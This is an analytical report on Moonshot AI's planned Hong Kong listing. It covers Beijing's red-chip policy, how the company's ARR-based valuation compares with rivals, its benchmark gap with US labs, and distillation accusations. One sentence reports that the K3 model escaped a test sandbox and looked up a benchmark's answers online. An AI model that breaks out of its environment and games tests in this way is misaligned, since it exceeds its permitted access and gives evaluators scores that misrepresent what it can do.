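The offshore route had narrowed a great deal, but it was still open to some companies. In June, a month after Moonshot told shareholders that it was giving up on that route, the CSRC cleared Momenta, whose listing company is in the Cayman Islands. Qi notes that this was the first approval in more than four months for a company with a similar structure.

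### Routine compliance or domestic control

The CSRC describes its policy as ordinary supervision. It said in a statement quoted by Macau Daily Times' *Capital markets* that some red-chip companies have "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks", and that it had told only a "small number" to change. Reuters' sources said the policy came from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, which worried that regulators had too little oversight of how these companies spent the money they raised.

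The range of companies affected supports this account, since a policy aimed only at AI labs would not have needed to cover consumer businesses. The red-chip applicants in the CSRC's queue on 20 March included a butcher and grocery chain, a hotpot chain and a cosmetics brand, according to ION Analytics.

One banker told ION Analytics that Beijing did not want crucial assets held offshore, and that in AI these assets were data, models and computing power. The lawyers and bankers it interviewed also thought Beijing might want to discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries.

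Their main example was Manus, an AI start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta completed its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025, but China's commerce ministry did not announce a review until 8 January. With an H-share company, Chinese regulators supervise the listed company itself, and they can see when foreign shareholders leave because the money has to pass through exchange controls.

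DeepSeek's fundraising in June supports the same conclusion. Gordon reports, citing The Information, that commercial investors such as Tencent accepted a five-year ban on selling their shares and got no voting rights, while a state AI fund got voting rights and faced no such ban. Still, DeepSeek's founder put in the largest sum, and the terms also protected his control of the company.

New York was hardly a realistic alternative to Hong Kong for Moonshot. Indirect listings in the United States fell from 55 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, according to Han Kun, and one lawyer told ION Analytics that the gate was "basically locked up for now". The Next Web therefore overstates how much choice Moonshot had when it treats the choice of Hong Kong over New York as a decision to keep the company's capital where Beijing can regulate it.

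Both explanations can be true, since closer control is a main purpose of the new compliance rules. The claim that Beijing singled out its leading labs is harder to support, because the evidence about motives comes largely from unnamed advisers and the CSRC cleared Momenta, another AI company, with its Cayman parent in place. Momenta makes driving systems, so regulators could still be holding language-model companies to a stricter standard, but Moonshot's failed attempt to get an exemption doesn't prove that they are.

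The joint venture is a better test of whether Beijing wants American money out. If the CSRC clears a listing in which the dollar funds keep their stakes, it will have brought Moonshot under closer supervision without forcing out its foreign owners.

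## What a $50 billion valuation rests on

Private investors valued Moonshot at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and at about $50 billion by October 2026. Its sales also grew very quickly, but the only public sales figures are a few round numbers, most of which Moonshot gave to investors while raising money.

### From $4.3 billion to $50 billion

Moonshot measures its sales by ARR, a yearly rate that can differ greatly from actual revenue for a year. The table shows the latest ARR figure beside each valuation LatePost listed in the article that 华尔街见闻 reprinted.

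| When | Valuation | Latest reported ARR |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $4.3 billion | None |
| May 2026 | Over $20 billion | $200 million |
| July 2026 | $35 billion, including the new money | $300 million (June) |
| September 2026 | $50 billion, before the new money | Over $1 billion (August) |

ARR had passed $100 million in early March. Bloomberg reported that it reached $200 million in April, while Shanghai Securities News said May, in a bulletin published by 华尔街见闻 as *ARR破3亿美元 月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*.

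In May Moonshot raised more than $2 billion from backers including Meituan, the state-owned phone operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*, a bulletin from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体, reported that by the end of June the company was seeking more money at a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion. It had hoped for $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, which, added to the pre-money valuation, gives the $35 billion in the table.

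That last round produced another misleading headline. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) carries a Bloomberg story that gives the valuation as US$35 billion, or S$45.21 billion, but the headline shows the Singapore dollar figure without the S.

*Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 22 July, less than a week after launching K3, Moonshot was already preparing to seek a $50 billion valuation. The latest ARR figure then was $300 million, from June. Investors who considered the price in July were therefore betting on K3 sales that had only begun to come in.

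### How much of the company the money buys

New investors' share of a company is the money they invest divided by the sum of that money and the pre-money valuation. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, Moonshot would sell 5.7 per cent of the company (3/53) to raise $3 billion, or 9.1 per cent (5/55) to raise $5 billion. An existing 10 per cent stake would shrink to about 9.4 per cent in the first case and 9.1 per cent in the second.

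In July Moonshot gave up 10 per cent of itself for $3.5 billion. At $50 billion it could raise the same amount for about 6.5 per cent, so a company whose price is climbing has a good reason to raise money in several rounds. (The private round brings in cash of its own, so if the share price held, the IPO would start from somewhat more than $50 billion and the percentages would be slightly lower.)

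A valuation of this kind is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has paid $50 billion for Moonshot, and investors in private rounds often negotiate protections that buyers in an IPO don't get.

### Two meanings of ARR

ARR originally stood for annual recurring revenue, a measure software companies use for subscriptions. Customers pay about the same amount every month, and the company knows from experience how many will renew, so the figure is a fairly good guide to next year's sales. ARR can also stand for annual run rate, which takes all recent revenue, including one-off projects and usage that may not continue, and scales it up to a year.

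Suppose an AI lab has these sales in August:

- $2 million from 100,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month
- $6 million from developers who pay for each token they use through the API
- $2 million for building a custom system for a bank

Its annual recurring revenue is $24 million, twelve times its monthly subscription income, and its annual run rate is $120 million. If every subscriber stays but the bank project ends and developers use half as many tokens in September, the run rate falls to $60 million while annual recurring revenue remains $24 million.

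The choice matters for Moonshot because the API accounted for more than 70 per cent of its revenue in June, according to 钛媒体. If the $300 million covered all its sales, subscriptions contributed less than $90 million. Some API customers probably spend steadily, so the strict figure would understate Moonshot's dependable income. But The Bamboo Works warns that developers' experiments and promotional credits can briefly raise usage, and a run rate treats that usage as if it would last all year.

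Most news reports about Moonshot use the phrase "annual recurring revenue" without explaining what the company counted. LatePost notes that Z.ai and MiniMax haven't clearly defined their figures either, while Anthropic's figure is a run rate.

K3's launch shows how much the timing can matter. In late July one person told Bloomberg that Moonshot's daily sales had risen at least sixfold since the launch. Six times June's pace would be about $1.8 billion a year, but Moonshot reportedly told investors that ARR in August was just over $1 billion. The person may have used a different baseline, or the launch rush may have faded. Moonshot had also temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of compute.

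Z.ai's accounts give a rough idea of how far ARR can exceed revenue. The company reported revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million) for the first half of 2026 and an ARR of $1.6 billion for August. If that ARR is August's revenue multiplied by 12, Z.ai took in about $133 million that month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. MiniMax's August ARR of more than $800 million is equivalent to about $67 million a month, compared with revenue of $117 million for the first half. Growth that fast is possible after a successful model launch, and the accounts for the second half will show whether it lasted.

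### How expensive Moonshot is next to its rivals

Dividing a company's valuation by its ARR gives a multiple, which makes companies of different sizes easier to compare. These are the figures for early September:

| Company | Valuation | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, using June's ARR | $50 billion | $0.3 billion | 167 |
| Moonshot, using August's ARR | $50 billion | $1 billion | 50 |
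| Z.ai | $66 billion | $1.6 billion (August) | 41 |
| MiniMax | About $15 billion | $0.8 billion (August) | 19 |

The multiple of 167, about four times Z.ai's, compares a September valuation with sales from before K3. Using the August figure, which came out ten days after LatePost reported the filing, removes most of that gap. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, says Moonshot aimed to reach $2 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, which would lower the multiple to 25.

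The comparison is still rough because the three companies may define ARR differently, and because Moonshot's valuation came from a private negotiation while the other two came from a stock market. MiniMax's valuation is also an estimate. The Bamboo Works put MiniMax's shares at about 175 times sales, apparently using 2025 sales. MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of that year and less than $117 million for the full year, so the company was worth somewhere between $9 billion and $20 billion. The table uses a figure near the middle of that range.

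The Bamboo Works also gives Z.ai a price-to-sales ratio of 577, and argues that Moonshot would need "a similarly high multiple" to reach $50 billion. The table gives Z.ai a ratio of 41 for the same month. At a valuation of $66 billion, a ratio of 577 implies sales of about $114 million, less than Z.ai's sales in the first half of 2026 alone, so the ratio must use sales from an earlier year. These ratios are useful only for comparing companies over the same period, and Moonshot has not published its revenue for 2025.

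### What happened to Z.ai and MiniMax

Investors in the January IPOs of Z.ai and MiniMax knew that both companies were losing a lot of money. Z.ai had revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025 and a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026). MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025, almost ten times its revenue.

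Even so, individual investors applied for more than 1,000 times the shares available to them in each offering, and large international investors asked for 36 times their portion of MiniMax's. Unofficial trading on the eve of Z.ai's debut pointed to a gain of only about 6 per cent. By mid-April, however, Z.ai had risen about 650 per cent from its IPO price and MiniMax about 450 per cent, according to *Manycore, the first of the Hangzhou ‘Little Dragons’ to go public* (Gordon, 2026).

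MiniMax had already passed its peak. Its shares reached HK$1,330 in March and began to fall quickly after it released its M3 model on 1 June. In July, the first restrictions on selling expired. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, valued the shares that could now be sold in Hong Kong at $11.5 billion. MiniMax itself sold another HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) of stock that month, more than three times what it had raised in January.

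By 22 October the shares had fallen below their IPO price, according to a headline listed with Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). They closed at a record low of HK$87.40 on 25 November, 93 per cent below the peak. *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, a report in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报, attributes the fall to the newly sellable shares, wider losses, tougher competition and pressure on compute supply.

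The launch of MiniMax's M4 model on 3 December then set off a rally. The shares traded at HK$180.20 early the next day, according to Faisal (2026), in *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips*, before giving up part of the gain. The market value in 伊万 (2026), in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*, implies that MiniMax has about 352 million shares. On that count, the company was worth about $4 billion at the November low and about $8 billion on the morning of 4 December. Its value fell from about 19 times its August ARR in September to 5 times in November, then recovered to 10 times in December.

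MiniMax's sales were growing while this happened, with more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The fall therefore came from investors paying much less for each dollar of sales.

Z.ai held up better, at least until the autumn. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reports that Z.ai was worth about $80 billion in early June. It was still worth $66 billion in early September. Its shares fell along with MiniMax's on several days in November. On 4 December they rose more than 19 per cent in the morning, then lost the whole gain.

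One possible reason for the difference is that Z.ai listed as a mainland company and MiniMax as a Cayman one. If the 12-month holding rule for H-share companies applies to Z.ai's early investors, they can't sell until January 2027, so its share price hasn't yet been tested by early investors being free to sell, as MiniMax's was in July. Moonshot would be in a similar position. If it sold 6 to 9 per cent of the company in the IPO and the existing owners couldn't sell for a year, trading in a small fraction of the shares would determine the valuation of the whole company.

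### Why an investor might pay $50 billion

The main argument for the valuation is Moonshot's growth. Its ARR tripled between March and June, then more than tripled again by August. Between May and September, its valuation grew two and a half times while its ARR grew about fivefold, so the valuation fell as a multiple of ARR. If ARR reaches $2 billion by the end of the year, an investor who bought at a $50 billion valuation will have paid a lower multiple than Z.ai traded at in September.

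Moonshot also had more demand than it could serve. When a company turns away subscribers because it lacks compute, raising money for more compute should lead fairly directly to more sales. That makes the case for raising billions stronger than it would be for a lab with spare compute.

A third source of revenue, licensing K3 to companies that host it, needs little compute from Moonshot. Under K3's licence, a company that earns more than $20 million over 12 months from hosting the model commercially must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 30 per cent of their revenue from K3. The model reached Amazon's platform on 18 September under a revenue-sharing deal, according to 光锥智能's *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026), a commentary on Moonshot's business. If Amazon sold $100 million of access and paid 30 per cent,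 Moonshot would receive $30 million while Amazon paid for the chips. No one has yet reported Moonshot's actual share or Amazon's sales of K3.

### Why an investor might refuse

Moonshot loses money, and growth alone won't necessarily fix that. A traditional software company spends very little to serve an extra customer, but LatePost points out that an AI lab spends a good deal on compute for each extra sale. A dollar of Moonshot's revenue may therefore be worth much less to shareholders than a dollar of an ordinary software company's subscription revenue. The multiples don't show how much less because they don't include costs.

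Price competition is a further risk. On 11 September Moonshot released K2.8 Preview, which 光锥智能 describes as nearly as capable as K3 at half the price. A customer who switches and uses the same number of tokens brings in half as much revenue. Moonshot may win enough new customers to make up for this, but it needs them quickly to meet its year-end target.

Scarcity also helped the January listings. Most large Chinese AI models belong to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, so investors who wanted shares in a company focused on models had few to choose from, as a fund manager told Caixin. Each new listing reduces that scarcity. StepFun, 01.AI and Baichuan are all working towards Hong Kong listings, and The Bamboo Works expects a glut to make investors choosier.

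Some analysts doubted these prices from the start. Around the time of the January listings, Citic Securities, a Chinese broker, valued MiniMax at 30 times its expected 2026 sales, based on comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic. That was well below MiniMax's market price at the time, and that price later fell much lower.

MiniMax's fall is the strongest evidence against the $50 billion figure. At MiniMax's early December multiple of 10, Moonshot would be worth about $10 billion on its August ARR and about $20 billion on its $2 billion target. At Z.ai's September multiple, it would be worth $41 billion on its August ARR. An investor can reasonably argue that Moonshot is growing faster than MiniMax and has a stronger model, but those advantages would have to justify a price several times higher per dollar of sales. Moonshot reached $50 billion by early October, before the worst of MiniMax's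 fall, and no later funding round has tested that valuation.

### What a prospectus would settle

Moonshot's ARR figures reached the press through people who knew what it had told investors. The company had every reason to present its sales favourably, although it would also have taken a serious risk by giving false numbers to people who would later see the accounts. A prospectus would replace them with audited revenue and answer several other questions:

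- **Losses:** how much Moonshot loses, whether the losses are growing more slowly than sales, and how long its cash would last without an IPO.
- **Compute bills:** how much it spends on serving customers and how much on training new models. The first amount determines its gross margin. If the margin is healthy, Moonshot could in principle make a profit by training less, but if it is close to zero, more sales won't help much.
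- **Customer mix:** how revenue divides between subscriptions, the API and payments from cloud companies, how much comes from outside China, and whether a few large customers account for most of it. Investors will also want to know how many customers stay, which a prospectus may or may not show.

The accounts' end date will also matter. Accounts to the end of June would leave out K3 and show ARR of about $300 million. Accounts to the end of September would include about eleven weeks of K3 sales and the cost of the compute needed to serve them.

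## How close Chinese models are to the US frontier

Coverage of the filing treated K3 as evidence that Chinese labs had nearly caught up. On 4 September The Next Web called the model "not a lagging imitation", but it supported this only with K3's size, and the largest open-weight model is not necessarily the best. KrASIA's August article on the private funding round gave better evidence when it cited K3's first place on a leaderboard for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that visitors see.

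Both articles relied on K3's launch in July. In the week of the filing, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a stronger model.

"Closing the gap" can mean several things:

- The best Chinese model's test scores are getting nearer to the best US model's.
- Chinese labs are taking fewer months to match a given US model.
- People who compare unlabelled answers choose the Chinese model about as often as the US one.
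- Chinese labs are catching up with the models that US labs keep from the public.

Rankings can place the same model differently on the same day. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported just after K3's launch that the model was first on the code leaderboard of Arena, a site where people vote on models' work, and third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Neither ranking included Mythos, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available.

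A company looking for a cheaper model needs one good enough for its everyday work, but a government that restricts chips to preserve its lead has more reason to care about the strongest models, including those that haven't been released.

### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores each model by a weighted average of its test results. The current version of its index, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In AA-Briefcase, one of the tests with the most weight, the model receives the files of a simulated business project, including spreadsheets, interview transcripts and exported chat messages. It has up to 500 steps to produce finished documents, which other AI models judge. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainers of an open-source program would accept the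 model's changes to it. The tests are in English, so a Chinese model gets no credit for being better in Chinese.

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models get too good for them. It released four new versions of the index between mid-June and late October, not counting a patch in August. Tests with secret questions or answers, which labs can't easily train for, made up 20 per cent of the score in version 4.1 and 60 per cent in version 5. The AI researcher Raschka warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

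Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 six points ahead of Kimi K2.6 at the end of April. The lead was 12 points when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 in June.

The table compares Moonshot's best score with the best US score at different points in the year. (The Claude models are Anthropic's.)

| Date | Index version | Best US score | Moonshot's best score | Gap |
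|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | GPT-5.5: 60 | K2.6: 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | K2.6: 43 | 17 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | K3: 57 | 3 |
| 7 September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | K3: 44 | 9 |
| 23 October | 4.3 or a patch of it | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| November | 5.0 or 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | K3.1 Pro: 46 | 19 |

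K3's score of 44 comes from an October report, but Fable 5.1 and Astra scored the same in October as in September, so the scale had probably not changed much.

### K3 from July to September

K3 closed most of the gap in July, cutting it from 17 points in June to 3 on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59. On two tests that were not yet part of the index, K3 came second on AA-Briefcase and first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine work across several business programs. Its main regression was in factual reliability. It answered more questions correctly than K2.6, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer, rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

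Other labs were catching up along with Moonshot. For most of the time since late 2022, one or two labs at a time had led the index, according to Artificial Analysis. From early June, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai all came within ten points of the leader. Two of those four are American, so K3 was close to the top partly because scores across the whole field had moved closer together.

K3 held third place for about a week. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) shows that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on 24 July, pushing K3 down to fourth. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66. By then, Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each gained two points since July without any change to the models, probably because of the August patch. If K3 also gained two points, it was 7 points behind Fable 5.1 when LatePost reported the filing on 2 September.

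Within days, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of the index, which put the gap at 9 points, up from 3 in July. Half of the increase came from the changed tests, which widened Fable 5's lead over K3 from 3 points to 6. The other half came from a new model, Fable 5.1, which scored 3 points above Fable 5.

K3 did especially badly on one of the new tests, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. K3 passed only 12.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 85 per cent in version 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been only 2 points ahead of K3 on the July index, passed 39.9 per cent of the tasks in version 4.0, and GPT-6 Astra passed 59.1 per cent. The new version also changed the time allowed for each task, and K3 works slowly, so it may have run out of time on some of them.

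### K3.1 Pro catches up for four days

Moonshot fixed that weakness within three months. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro passed 67 per cent of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it in October. It scored 55 overall, 11 points higher than K3. Willison noted that this put it 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

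Willison counted only Opus 5.5 ahead of K3.1 Pro, but Franzen ranked K3.1 Pro fourth. The difference may be partly because Willison's list leaves out Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had reached second place on 28 September, according to Artificial Analysis.

Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis switched to version 5. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and K3.1 Pro fell to 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 without either company releasing anything. Astra went from 2 points behind K3.1 Pro to 11 ahead.

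Science tasks explain much of the gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5. Version 5 gives 15 per cent of its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. In Moonshot's own comparison, which Franzen reproduces, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 per cent on this test, Opus 5.5 scored 63.3 and Astra 68.1. If Artificial Analysis got similar results, the test accounts for nearly 4 of the 12 points between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 (0.15 × 25.2). The new version also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which K3.1 Pro had been almost level with Opus 5.5.

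Moonshot may also have trained its models to do well on public tests, which would hurt their scores now that a larger share of the tests are secret. That may account for some of the drop, but Terminal-Bench-Science is a public test, and K3 did well in July on two tests with secret tasks. Some US models also scored lower on version 5. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 53 to 50, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model a score of 49 or 50, depending on the setting, down from 53.

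The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro was similarly uneven. K3.1 Pro gained 54 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 15 on AutomationBench-AA, but only 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and 2 on a test of research-level physics. Moonshot's extra training seems to have made the model much better at long jobs with tools and only a little better at hard science. K3.1 Pro could therefore be close to the best US models for a software company but well behind them for a physics laboratory.

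Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a few days after K3.1 Pro became available to download. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) and still has K3.1 Pro at 46 (*Kimi*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and that its advantage is on difficult, complex or long tasks. If so, many users would barely notice the 7-point gap between those two models, though they might still notice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro.

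### Moonshot's own scores

For its headline coding claim, Moonshot AI reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Artificial Analysis measured a slightly higher score for K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot also reported narrow wins over both Opus 5.5 and Astra on a test of complex agent tasks, and larger ones on extended coding. These results are weaker evidence because, as Franzen points out, Moonshot combined its own tests with scores published elsewhere, and the models ran under different conditions and with different agent software.

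Even under identical conditions, test results can be misleading if a model cheats. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and found a benchmark's answers online. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase without internet access, which should prevent this kind of cheating, so K3's second place there is fairly convincing.

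### Level on coding, behind on hacking

K3.1 Pro matches the leading models at coding, but Moonshot concedes that it still trails the best closed models at exploiting real software flaws. On Moonshot's in-house test of that skill, K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 33.3 per cent for K3.

Some of that shortfall was deliberate. A version trained without Moonshot's cuts to cybersecurity material solved 90.5 per cent, nearly 10 points more than the released model, so the released model's score understates what Moonshot can build.

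Which of K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash ranks higher depends on the hacking test used. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored below V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 per cent. On an outside test, Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro beat a version of the same DeepSeek model by 64 per cent to 57.

### The same score in less time

The top-line scores also don't reflect how long each model works. K3.1 Pro scores 46 and takes about 39 minutes per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model scores 43 in about 3 minutes per task on its lowest effort setting, and 52 in less than 7 minutes on medium. Moonshot's High Speed version also scores 46 and takes about 16 minutes, which is still much slower than the OpenAI model on either setting.

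K3 had the same problem. On AA-Briefcase it took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5, as Artificial Analysis found, because it took many steps, wrote a lot of text and ran slowly on Moonshot's servers. The last of these depends partly on how many chips Moonshot has, so the difference in time is not purely a difference between models. A customer waiting for an answer will notice it either way. (Slowness is not peculiar to Chinese models: Fable 5.2 takes about 44 minutes per task, but it scores 65.)

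### What people prefer

For Arena's front-end leaderboard, developers see two models' attempts at the same web page and pick the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of their direct comparisons. K3's initial rating was 1,679, which placed it first overall and in six of seven subcategories.

This was a real but narrow advantage over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both scored higher on the Intelligence Index. Voters can quickly judge whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but not whether the code will be easy to maintain. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later showed how far K3 trailed on long technical jobs. Axios had warned on launch day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might make K3 look more reliable than it was.

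Social media posts are even weaker evidence. When K3.1 Pro came out, Franzen reported an allegation on X that paid influencers had promoted it. The allegation is a reason to discount enthusiastic posts about the model, but paid promotion would not change how many tasks it passed when Artificial Analysis tested it.

### How many months behind

One way to estimate the delay is to count the time since the release of the earliest US model that beats the Chinese one on the same version of the index. For K3, released in July, that model was Fable 5, released on 9 June, which makes the delay just over five weeks. But K3 scored only 2 points higher than GPT-5.5, and Artificial Analysis described the two as comparable. GPT-5.5 was already leading the index on 30 April, so counting from that model makes the delay at least 11 weeks.

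The estimated delay for K3.1 Pro depends on the version of the index. On the October version, the first US model to beat it was Opus 5.5, which took the top spot a month earlier, on 22 September. On version 5, Fable 5.1 also beats it, so the delay is more than seven weeks. If an older US model would also score above 46, the delay is even longer.

Both calculations measure Moonshot on the day it releases a model, when it compares best with US labs. Those labs release models so often that Moonshot's position can change within days. In the last ten days of September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, and Google returned to the top three labs with Gemini 4 Argon.

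### Models the public can't use

RANE's warning about Mythos matters less for ordinary work than it might seem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. If the July versions were related in the same way, the gap between K3 and Fable 5 was a reasonable guide to the gap between K3 and Mythos on office work and most coding, but not on hacking or biology.

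US labs also finish models before they announce them. Anthropic let Artificial Analysis test both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 before release, so public rankings are always somewhat behind what the leading labs have. Moonshot has unreleased models too, including the version of K3.1 Pro that is stronger at hacking. The gap between Moonshot's and the US labs' unreleased models could therefore be smaller than the public one, but public scores can't show whether it is.

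### September and December

In early September Moonshot was much closer to the best US models than it had been in June, which supports the broad claim in the filing coverage. It had come very close to the frontier for about a week, but the gap then widened, from 3 points in July to somewhere between 7 and 9 when the news broke. At that point K3 trailed Fable 5, which was already 12 weeks old.

By early December the overall score no longer supported the claim. K3.1 Pro was 19 points behind Fable 5.2, and on version 5 of the index it had still not matched Fable 5.1, which led the index when LatePost reported the filing. Moonshot had caught up on some kinds of work, though. In October K3.1 Pro was level with Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ahead of it on AutomationBench-AA, by 73 per cent to 70.

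Moonshot's delay behind the US labs, measured in months, changed much less than the scores. In both September and December, a US model about three months old beat Moonshot's best, and the true delay could be longer because older US models may have beaten it too. This suggests that Moonshot stayed a few months behind the US labs without clearly gaining on them.

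## Whether Kimi K3 was built on US models' outputs

A lab that trained its models on US models' answers would tend to stay a few months behind them, because it could only copy models that were already available. Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' progress partly to such training, and in July the White House's science adviser said the same of K3. If they are right, anyone buying Moonshot's shares needs to know how well the company could build its next model without access to US models.

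### What distillation is

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to make the tokens in those answers more probable.

A lab that owns the teacher model can give the student more information than an outsider can, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" 70 per cent, "so" 20 per cent and everything else 10 per cent, while the student gives them 40, 40 and 20. A standard measure of the mismatch adds up p × log(p/q) over the options, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Here the total is about 0.18, and training reduces it towards zero. The student learns that "so" was acceptable but less likely. An outsider who receives only the word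 "therefore" would need many answers to the same prompt to learn this. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a paper on a small model for engineering work, describes a version in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step.

Moonshot did something similar with its own models. According to notes on K3's technical report posted on Hugging Face, the company first trained the model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to make nine expert versions for different subjects and levels of effort, and then distilled the nine into one. The word "distillation" in an account of K3's training is therefore not evidence that Moonshot copied from anyone else.

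Distillation (training a model on another model's answers) also differs from stealing weights, although headlines conflate the two. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) is about distillation. A distiller has only examples of what Claude wrote and still has to train a model on them, whereas someone who stole Claude's weights could run Claude itself without any training.

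Labs also collect AI-written text by accident, because the web now contains so much of it. A model trained on recent web pages may sound like Claude, or even call itself Claude, even if its developer never sent Claude a prompt, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that a developer deliberately collected Claude's outputs.

Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for copying that is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. It accepts distillation itself as a legitimate method. Fortune (2026) reported that the American lab Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, so Thinking Machines didn't need fraudulent accounts to use it.

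### What a student can learn

Answers are the simplest thing to transfer. If the teacher model also writes out its reasoning, the student model can learn how to break a problem into steps and check them. Records of agents at work can teach it which tool to use next and what to do when a command fails. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which passes on some of the teacher's judgement as well as its wording.

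None of this replaces pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Claude's answers also don't show how to design a model's layers, and they don't supply the chips needed to train 2.8 trillion parameters or to serve customers.

### Who accused whom

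US accusers have named different Chinese companies at different times:

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Staff got around access restrictions to collect outputs |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28 million exchanges |
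| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, White House | Moonshot | Distilled Claude Fable to develop K3 |
| 8 September | US agencies | Six Chinese companies | Extracted capabilities from US models |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Seven Chinese labs | About 190 million exchanges by the five labs with published totals |

Just Security reports that OpenAI made its claim to a committee of the House of Representatives. The claim was about DeepSeek, so it isn't direct evidence about K3. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers the June accusation, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* covers the government advisory.

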